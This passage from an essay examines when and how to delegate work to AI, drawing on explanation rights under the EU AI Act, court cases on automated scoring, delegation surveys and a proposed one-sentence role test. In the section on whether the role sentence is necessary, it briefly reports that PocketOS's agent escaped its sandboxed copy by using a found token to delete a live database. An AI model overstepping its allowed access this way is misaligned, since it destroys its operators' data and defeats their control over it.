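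It is less clear how much an organisation has to explain. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) treats the reason an AI produced a particular output for a particular person as part of its "role". BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, calls for organisations to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how those data led to the result. Both go well beyond what the AI does to include its method and reasons.

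Often this disagreement won't matter, because Article 86 also covers the main points of the decision, and the reasons are among them. If the AI refuses the applicant over her savings, the office has to tell her so. But if the AI gives her a high fraud score and a caseworker refuses her because of it, the office could give "a high fraud score" as the main point. Whether she can find out why the score was high then depends on how broadly a court reads "role".

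*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that lawmakers added Article 86 late in the drafting process. Using credit scoring as its example, the paper argues that methods for generating explanations automatically are inadequate and calls for "justifiable AI" instead. An explanation in the usual sense describes how a decision was reached, while a justification shows that it was right under some rule. For example, "Savings counted for 40 percent of your score" is an explanation, but "Your savings are over the £16,000 limit" is a justification, which the applicant can dispute by showing that their savings aren't over the limit.

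Even a full explanation under Article 86 wouldn't change the decision. If the explanation suggests that the office broke the Act, the applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems. The regulator takes complaints into account in its inspections, but the Act doesn't give it the power to decide housing benefit appeals, so she would still have to use the ordinary appeal process.

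She also has to ask for the explanation, which she is unlikely to do if she doesn't know an AI took part. BEUC wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to promptly give reasons for any refusal to explain. Offices that rent their software may find this difficult. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes standard cards that could help them understand and pass on explanations of individual decisions.

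### When the right applies

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the date Article 113 sets for every part of the Act without its own starting date. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives the same date.

In practice, most people will probably have to wait until December 2, 2027 to use Article 86. It covers only high-risk systems, and the July amendment postponed until that date the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, as *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, explains. Before then, an office that receives a request can argue that its AI isn't yet high-risk in law. The applicant could reply that Annex III already lists benefit systems and that Article 86 refers to the list. The office seems to have the better argument, because the heading of Annex III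 defines these systems by reference to one of the postponed rules. The amendment also postponed the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them.

If an organisation starts using a high-risk system before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers that system only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed, a deadline also listed in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Dublin office could therefore start using its AI in 2027, leave the design unchanged, and have no duty to explain decisions under Article 86 until that date. A private lender with an old, unchanged system has no final deadline, although the GDPR would still cover some of its decisions.

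### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on what an explanation must contain under the GDPR. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

An honest role sentence would have been "Dun & Bradstreet's software assesses each customer's credit, and the phone company relies on the result." CK knew this but still couldn't contest the refusal. Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, and explained only that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her.

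An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done its duty. CK went back to court. This time the judges asked an expert what the company would have to disclose, and he or she listed:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address
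- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answers.

The Austrian judges had asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result, because they can't contest a decision properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, and it must let the person understand which of their data the system used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also be able to understand how the system used them.

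Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and easy to understand. A bare statement of the AI's role is easy to understand but leaves out which data the system used. The court suggested that the Austrian judges could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different data.

Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For the housing applicant, it could be "If your savings had been £16,000 or less, we would not have refused you." She would know at once that something was wrong. But "If your fraud score had been below 70, we would not have refused you" would be equally true and would not help her. An office could also choose a counterfactual that encourages people to change their circumstances rather than challenge the decision, such as "If you had rented a cheaper flat, you would have qualified."

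A short explanation is also hard to check. The Austrian judges saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet had given CK false information, and a plain, concise statement can still be false. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the assessment it gave the phone company differed from the score it sent her. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally put trade secrets first was therefore invalid in these cases. Role sentences could work similarly, with the applicant getting the plain version and an independent official checking it against the records.

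BEUC argues that the ruling should also guide how courts read Article 86, because both laws require "meaningful" information and aim to help people exercise their rights. This is plausible, but the ruling concerns only the GDPR.

### The Houston teachers

A dispute in Houston, Texas, shows that knowing a system's role can be of little help. The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program that used test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. The district used the scores to help decide which teachers to keep, and aimed to part with 85 percent of those the program rated ineffective.

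The teachers knew all this, but they couldn't check their scores. SAS, the company that ran the program, treated its formulas and code as trade secrets, and the district didn't verify the results itself. The teachers' union sued.

In 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, dismissed some of the claims but allowed the teachers to go to trial on whether the district had denied them a fair procedure. The district had accepted that errors in the data or the code could make a score wrong, but said it couldn't correct one teacher's score alone because a new calculation might change everyone else's. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

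The teachers could not check what the decision rested on, and nobody could correct an individual score for them. But they knew that the program's scores influenced dismissals, so they knew what to challenge. If the district had said only that it considered "a range of evidence", they might never have asked about the program. Even so, they needed a union, lawyers and an expert witness to make any progress, and a single applicant refused housing benefit is unlikely to have that support.

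### Feeling fairly treated and winning

Most experiments on contesting AI decisions measure whether people think a process is fair. They don't measure whether people succeed in overturning wrong decisions.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people a fictional process for approving loans. The researchers varied whether the process included an explanation, a human check on the algorithm and a right to contest the decision. The loan was for either a holiday or a home.

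Participants who got an explanation rated the information they received as fairer, and those who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either rating, or that it mattered whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Human oversight may even have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. An office that ends its one-sentence description of the AI's role with "and the caseworker decides" may therefore reassure applicants less than it expects. Participants tended to rate their say and their influence over the outcome as low, even when they could appeal.

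When Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision, people preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Yurrita and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether being able to appeal makes the original process seem fairer. They also report that Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several designs for appeals and found that none made people think the process was fairer.

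None of this shows whether a role sentence helps people win. The number of wrong decisions that appeals correct is

C = W × a × s

where W is the number of people wrongly refused, a is the share of them who challenge the refusal, and s is the share of those challenges that succeed. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 100 people, 10 of them challenge it and six win. If adding a role sentence to the letter led 20 people to challenge and the success rate stayed the same, 12 would win. But if the extra challengers wrote only "please look again" and the success rate fell to 30 percent, the office would still correct only six mistakes.

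The role sentence probably increases a more than s, because it gives people a reason to ask. An explanation of what the decision rested on should increase s as well. Increasing a could make a big difference. In 2023, patients appealed only about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, an American health-policy research group. Insurers fully or partly reversed about 82 percent of the refusals that patients appealed. As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, the success rate would probably fall if everyone appealed, but many of those who didn't appeal might well have won.

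People may also need help from others. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and asked them to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. After someone reported an address, the system would estimate the probability that the owner was letting it illegally.

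The participants wanted information that would help them understand the decision and do something about it. They also wanted to discuss it with officials, get help from people such as legal advisers, hear from others in the same position, and know clearly who was responsible. A role sentence that names a person makes responsibility clearer and gives them someone to contact, but it can't replace a conversation or legal help. The interviews were about an imagined accusation, so people facing a real one might want other things.

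### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish descriptions of the algorithms they use, which an applicant could in principle read before challenging a decision. Each record under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard begins with a short description in plain English, then gives details such as how the tool fits into a decision and how people can appeal. The Netherlands has a national register with hundreds of entries, and Amsterdam has had its own since 2020.

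The registers have been far from complete. The British government made records compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found that only 33 were published by January 2025, though more have followed. The rule doesn't cover local councils, which run housing benefit, so the invented office wouldn't have to publish anything. In the Netherlands, the national audit office counted 433 AI systems in central government in 2024 and found only about 5 percent of them in the national register.

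An entry can also describe a system that nobody is using. The holiday-letting system that Yurrita and colleagues used in their interviews has been in Amsterdam's register since 2020. The pandemic delayed data collection, and the city still hadn't started using the system by the time of their study, so a resident who read the entry might have worried about a score that didn't exist.

There seems to be no documented case of someone overturning a decision because of a register entry. Each entry describes a system, not individual decisions, so an applicant can't use it to find out whether the system handled her case or what it concluded. The entries are probably more useful to journalists, campaigners and lawyers who want to challenge a whole system. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, has built its own register of government algorithms, partly from freedom-of-information requests.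 This suggests that such groups want the information and that the official records haven't given them enough of it.

### Reassurance without help

A clear role sentence might reassure people about a decision without helping them challenge it. An applicant who reads "The AI checks each form, and a caseworker makes the final decision" in a refusal letter may assume that the refusal was correct and give up. If the refusal was wrong, she would have been better off with a vaguer letter that made her suspicious.

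Some evidence supports this worry. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations changed how fair people thought an AI was, and that this perception was related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. However, the participants were making decisions about other people. Someone who has just lost her housing benefit has much more reason to look for a mistake, so she may be harder to reassure.

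Drawing on earlier work by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that an accurate account of a decision isn't a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to the decision. BEUC also warns that without proper guidance Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation".

The best reply is that people who know the AI's role know what to ask for next. Someone told "Nobody has read your form" can ask for a person to read it, and someone told "The AI compared your form with your payslips" can ask which payslips. An earlier experiment by Schoeffer and others gives this reply some support. In it, according to Yurrita and colleagues, explanations made people think the information was fairer but also led them to question how the process worked. If role sentences have the same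 effect, some readers will both feel reassured and ask better questions.

How a sentence affects people probably depends on its content. "A caseworker makes the final decision" suggests that someone has already checked, so it may discourage an appeal, and it does real harm if the caseworkers accept everything the AI recommends. An admission that nobody checked is more likely to encourage one. The office can also avoid relying on the applicant to work out her next question, by putting the answers in the letter:

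"The AI refused your application without anyone reading your form. The head of benefits is responsible for the refusal. The AI recorded your savings as £17,000, which is over the £16,000 limit. If that figure is wrong, or you want a person to read your form, you can write to the benefits review officer by March 14."

This is three sentences instead of one, and it covers all five things the applicant needs to know. The office could test how much each part helps by sending some refused applicants its usual letter, others the usual letter with the role sentence added, and the rest the full version. Experienced caseworkers would later reread a random sample of refusals from each group to find the wrong ones, and managers would count how many of those applicants had already got the decision changed. The office would then have to correct the remaining wrong refusals, whichever letter the applicants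 had received.

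## How the test compares with other ways of choosing what to delegate

People already use other criteria to choose what to hand to an AI, such as how much they trust it, how bad a mistake would be, or whether anyone can check the result. These criteria often give different results from the one-sentence test, and several exclude far more tasks.

### What people say they would delegate

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) is an early survey of what makes people willing to delegate a task to AI. It covered 100 tasks, from diagnosing flu to reading a child a bedtime story, and collected about 1,000 responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant saw one task and rated its difficulty, its risks and their trust in an AI to do it. Half of them, who imagined doing the task themselves, also rated how much they enjoyed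 or valued it. Everyone then chose between no AI, a person leading with an AI's help, an AI leading with a person's help, and full automation.

Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability, at 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, neither risk nor the wish for an AI that could explain its reasons had a clear link with the answers. The average answer was not close to full automation for any of the 100 tasks.

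The result for trust is less informative than it looks, because "I trust the AI to do this reliably" is already close to "I would let the AI do this". A comparison between two tasks is more informative. Participants thought an AI could read their child a bedtime story nearly as well as it could schedule an important meeting, but they were much less willing to delegate the story. Only about five people rated each task in each half of the survey, so this is weak evidence. Still, "The AI reads my daughter her bedtime story" describes a clear role that many parents would want to keep for themselves.

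Later surveys have mostly agreed about trust. Cvetkovic and Bittner (2022), in *Task Delegability to AI*, asked 93 people, mostly postgraduate students, the same questions about 14 research tasks such as reviewing literature. Trust was the only one of the four factors with a statistically significant effect, and participants chose full automation in 10 percent of answers. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks at work and at home. A one-point rise in trust, on a five-point scale, went with a rise of about half a point in how much of the task people wanted the AI to do. In 15 percent of answers, they wanted it to do the entire task. *If AI Can Do It, It Should?* (2026) reports more openness to full automation than earlier work, but it had only 17 participants, all students in scientific and technical subjects.

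These surveys measure what people want, and people can want to delegate the wrong things. When He and colleagues had people review an AI agent's plans, their trust was well placed only about half the time. The surveys also can't show whether describability affects people's choices, because the researchers described every task for the respondents.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people how they would want the AI to do each task, which is close to asking for a role sentence. One participant wanted help with scheduling but told the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only about 9 percent of the usable answers explicitly kept a review, a veto or the final decision for a person. The researchers didn't ask about limits, so more people may have wanted them. A manager who relies on colleagues to mention limits unprompted will probably miss many of them.

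### Features of the task

Tomašev and colleagues approach the choice from the side of the task. Besides verifiability and reversibility, their eleven characteristics are:

- complexity, uncertainty, duration and cost
- criticality, or how serious a failure would be
- the resources the task needs and the constraints on how to do it
- contextuality, or how much background information the AI needs, some of which may be private
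- subjectivity, or how far success is a matter of taste

How to delegate a task depends partly on how easily the result can be checked, how subjective it is, and whether it can be undone. A delegator needs little trust in whoever produces a mathematical proof, because a computer can check it. Designing an attractive logo usually takes repeated feedback from a person, and an action that nobody can undo calls for stricter controls on authority.

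Tomašev and colleagues probably left out describability because it depends on the arrangement as well as the task. They give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task and sending one as an example of an irreversible task. "Dealing with applicants' emails" could mean either, so nobody can judge how reversible it is without knowing what the AI will do. Applying the other criteria therefore depends on a clear description of the AI's role, which the one-sentence test requires.

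There is some evidence that people care about reversibility. Pochampally and colleagues chose five student tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility. Trust fell when the agent emailed a professor but not when it checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, although the researchers considered the assignment higher in stakes. They suggest that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to other people. But only the email task had both features, and the agent didn't submit the assignment, so students still had time to catch a mistake.

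People may not delegate less when an action is hard to undo. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, watched 73 students manage posts and user accounts in a web application. Fifty of them had an AI assistant, and they used it about as readily for deletions as for other operations. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion task and 0.25 for each update, a difference that could be due to chance. However, half of these students had been told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and deleting a practice account does no harm. The message counts also don't show whether students took more care over deletions. The researchers still advise designers to build previews, confirmations and ways to undo an action into the assistant, rather than assume that users will restrain themselves. An office should likewise ask explicitly whether an action can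 be undone, and not expect staff to think of it.

### When an agent is worth building

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* is about a narrower choice, whether a software team should build an agent or something simpler. A good candidate meets most of these criteria:

- Nobody can reliably fix the steps in advance.
- The work involves messy or ambiguous information that fixed rules handle badly.
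- The system has to act across several other systems.
- Someone can tell whether the work is going well before it does harm.
- Approvals, reversible actions or other limits can contain the damage.
- The team can state in advance how much better than the alternative the agent must be.

The team shouldn't build an agent, however many criteria it meets, if a fixed procedure already works well enough, nobody can verify the outcome, or the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. It also shouldn't use several agents just because the design looks neat.

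The paper's hospital discharge agent meets all six criteria, with a target of at least 20 percent fewer delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. An agent that reviews changes to software fails four of them, because the work is well defined and an ordinary AI model could do it without an agent's independence. The one-sentence test would have approved this second agent even though it wasn't worth building, because its role would have been easy to state: "The AI comments on each proposed change to the code, and the developer decides which comments to accept and answers for the result."

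The ban on high-stakes actions allows the hospital agent to prepare a discharge, even though a medication error could kill someone, because a clinician signs it. The ban therefore has to apply to what the agent may do by itself, and a team can't apply it until somebody has stated the agent's role.

### A sentence for nearly every task

O*NET, a US database of occupations, describes work in roughly the form the test requires. Its 18,796 task statements, most of them about a sentence long, cover 923 occupations. If a clear description were enough, almost all paid work would be suitable for AI.

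These statements describe a worker's task, so they usually don't say where an AI should stop or who would answer for it. A manager could easily add both. "The AI diagnoses and repairs heating systems and leaves gas leaks to an engineer, and the head of maintenance answers for its work" has all five parts, but software can't physically repair a heating system. The sentence is false, so it fails the honesty requirement, but someone would have to find out what the AI can do before noticing that.

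*The Delegation Divide* estimates how much of this describable work an agent could do with October 2026 technology. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every O*NET statement, and the lower rating counted when they disagreed. An agent had no meaningful role in 25.9 percent of the tasks, while 24.1 percent allowed step-by-step assistance, 47.6 percent partial delegation, and only 2.4 percent full delegation.

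The models also recorded obstacles to delegation. Many tasks need a body, or access to systems and places that an agent wouldn't normally have. In professional jobs, law, licensing or liability required a person to do or sign for about 45 percent of the work, weighted by importance and frequency. A role sentence might not mention any of these obstacles.

AI models did the rating, and the results depend heavily on which model the researchers used and how they prompted it. The share of the world's working time rated at least partly delegable is 35 percent using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51 percent using Haiku's. When the researchers told Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools, the share of a 1,500-task sample it rated at least partly delegable rose from 38 to 57 percent.

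A group of people also rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models' combined rating on 71 percent. One of the paper's authors led the group, so this wasn't an independent check. The group was more generous than the models, but still thought an agent could completely take over only 50 of the tasks, although all 300 had a description. The index also measures what is technically possible, and some of those 50 would still be unwise to delegate.

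### Six tasks compared

The table scores six tasks on describability and three rival criteria. The scores are rough judgements, and a backup or a different working arrangement could change several of them.

| Task | Describable? | Checkable? | Reversible? | High-stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting references | Yes | Yes, against the style guide | Yes, if the author keeps the original | No |
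| Refusing housing benefit | Yes | Yes, but a proper check takes about as long as deciding the claim | Partly; the office can pay arrears but can't undo an eviction | Yes |
| Finding a proof that a proof checker accepts | Yes | Yes, by computer | Yes | Rarely |
| Talking an idea through | Only loosely | Hardly, because there is no right answer | Mostly | Usually not |
| Deleting old records | Yes | Yes, but only before the deletion | Only from a backup | Depends on the records |
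| "Running our marketing" | No | Slowly; sales figures arrive late and have many causes | Depends on what the AI does | Depends on what the AI does |

Four of the six tasks pass the one-sentence test. Two of these, reformatting references and finding a proof, also do well on the other criteria. The other two could do serious damage.

### A proof too long to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Claude's role fits in a sentence: "The AI works with Alpöge to find a proof that the proof checker accepts, and he answers for it."

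Almost everything else about the proof was hard to take in. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper, only source code for Lean, a system in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code had about 17 million lines. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish, and would probably still not understand it.

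People who use and develop Lean certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

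*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reports that a separate set of checks on all 175,187 files found no errors.

People could know that the proof was correct without trusting Claude or following its reasoning, but they did have to read the short statement of the hypothesis. If that statement had differed slightly from what Riemann proposed, the computer could have confirmed a proof of the wrong theorem. It was therefore essential to have a clear description of the result, rather than of Claude's role. This favours the versions of the rule that ask delegators to describe what "done" looks like.

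A check like this covers only what the delegator asked for. Anyone who also wanted to understand why the hypothesis is true had to wait. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it was unfinished and relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove. Most offices also have nothing as dependable as Lean, and no program can certify that a tenancy is genuine or that a letter is kind.

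### Dangerous passes and harmless failures

The housing office's sentence about refusing applicants without anyone reading their forms easily passes the one-sentence test, although a woman wrongly refused could lose her flat. The sentence at least lets councillors see what they are approving, but that protects applicants only if the councillors read it and object.

The sentence "The AI deletes applicants' records seven years after their last claim, and the records manager answers for the deletions" is just as clear, but it doesn't show that one of those applicants might be in the middle of an appeal.

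The test can also make the opposite error and reject something harmless. Suppose a woman who bakes cakes as a hobby lets an AI "run the marketing", with £20 to spend and an account that has 40 followers. She can't say what it will do from one week to the next, so the arrangement fails the test, but the worst likely outcome is losing £20 and publishing an embarrassing post. The jewellery maker in Voloshin's example took a much bigger risk by giving an equally vague instruction to an agent that could negotiate large orders.

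### Whether the sentence is necessary

Supporters of the test can accept that some dangerous delegations pass it. They can say that the test is only a quick first screen, and that a role sentence is necessary for sensible delegation but not sufficient. Harmless delegations that fail the test are more of a problem for this defence, because a single sensible delegation without a role sentence shows that the sentence isn't necessary.

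Open-ended conversation is the hardest case for the test. A person talking through a business idea may want objections, then encouragement, then a better idea, and she may not know which until she hears the reply. She could write, "The AI discusses my idea with me, and I decide what to do." This is honest and excludes any action outside the conversation, so a lenient reader would pass it. But it is so vague that it would be equally true of an AI that found a fatal flaw in her plan and one that only flattered her. A strict reader might insist on "The AI lists objections to my plan", which would needlessly rule out much of what makes the conversation useful.

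A clearer sentence wouldn't settle whether to delegate more personal conversations either. One participant in Wheeler and colleagues' study wanted an AI to help with emotional distress by being "a sounding board". That role is fairly clear, but participants wanted AI to do less in mental health and emotional support than in any other area.

A better argument for requiring the sentence is that managers can't apply the other criteria until they state the AI's role. Reversibility and stakes depend on what the AI does. An AI that suggests slogans can do little harm, while one that signs contracts can ruin a company. This is why nobody can fill in two of the cells in the last row of the table.

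This argument also has an exception. If the setting limits what can go wrong, the delegator knows roughly how bad the outcome could be without knowing the role. This is true for the baker, and for an engineer who lets an agent try anything on a disposable copy of a system. The test should therefore require either a role sentence or a setting that makes the worst outcome tolerable. But the setting has to limit the harm in fact, not just in appearance. PocketOS's agent was working in a separate copy of the company's system until it found a token that let it delete the live database. A conversation can also lead to harm outside it if the person is about to change her medication because of it.

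Whether the test is a worthwhile screen also depends on its costs. Suppose a council considers n tasks, of which b would be unwise to delegate and g would be sensible. The test stops a share r of the unwise delegations and, by mistake, a share f of the sensible ones. The time it saves is

b × r × H − g × f × B − n × c

where H is the number of hours an unwise delegation wastes, B is the number a sensible one saves, and c is the time it takes to write a sentence.

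Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are unwise to delegate, and the test stops four of those along with four of the 80 sensible ones. If H is 40 hours, B is 10 and each sentence takes ten minutes, the test saves the council about 103 hours. If an unwise delegation wastes only five hours, the council loses about 37 hours by using the test. These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured r or f for real tasks, but they show why the test suits consequential work better than trivial work. In the first case, the test is worthwhile even though it misses 16 of the 20 unwise delegations.

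### An order for the questions

The criteria work better in sequence than as rivals. One reasonable order is:

1. Could anything serious go wrong in this setting, whatever the AI does? If not, try it without a sentence.
2. Can someone write an honest role sentence? If not, split the task or keep it.
3. May the AI take this role, and do the people involved want it to? The law may require a person, or someone may value doing the work.
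4. How bad would a mistake be, and could anyone undo it? If it would be serious and permanent, have the AI propose the action and leave a person to carry it out.
5. Who or what will check the work, at what cost, and will the check come in time? Contract-first decomposition belongs here, for tasks that are too hard to check whole.
6. Would ordinary software or a person do the job as well? If an AI is still the best choice, decide in advance how much better it has to be.

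A team that gets through all six can then write a specification, such as an Agentic Delegation Policy. The role sentence comes early because the later questions depend on it and it takes only a few minutes. Nobody seems to have tested this order, and the managers will sometimes need to rewrite the sentence after answering later questions.

Deleting the wrong old record could harm an applicant, so the managers need a role sentence. The one about deleting records once they are seven years old passes the test. Even if the council's rules allow software to do this, the fourth question raises a problem, because nobody can recover a deleted file without a backup. The managers therefore change "deletes" to "lists for deletion", and the records manager agrees to check the list against open appeals every month.

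At the last question, they realise that finding files more than seven years old takes only a date and a simple program. They might need an AI only to read old correspondence for signs of a dispute that nobody entered in the system. Their new sentence is "The AI flags old files that mention an unresolved dispute, and the records manager decides what to delete and answers for it."
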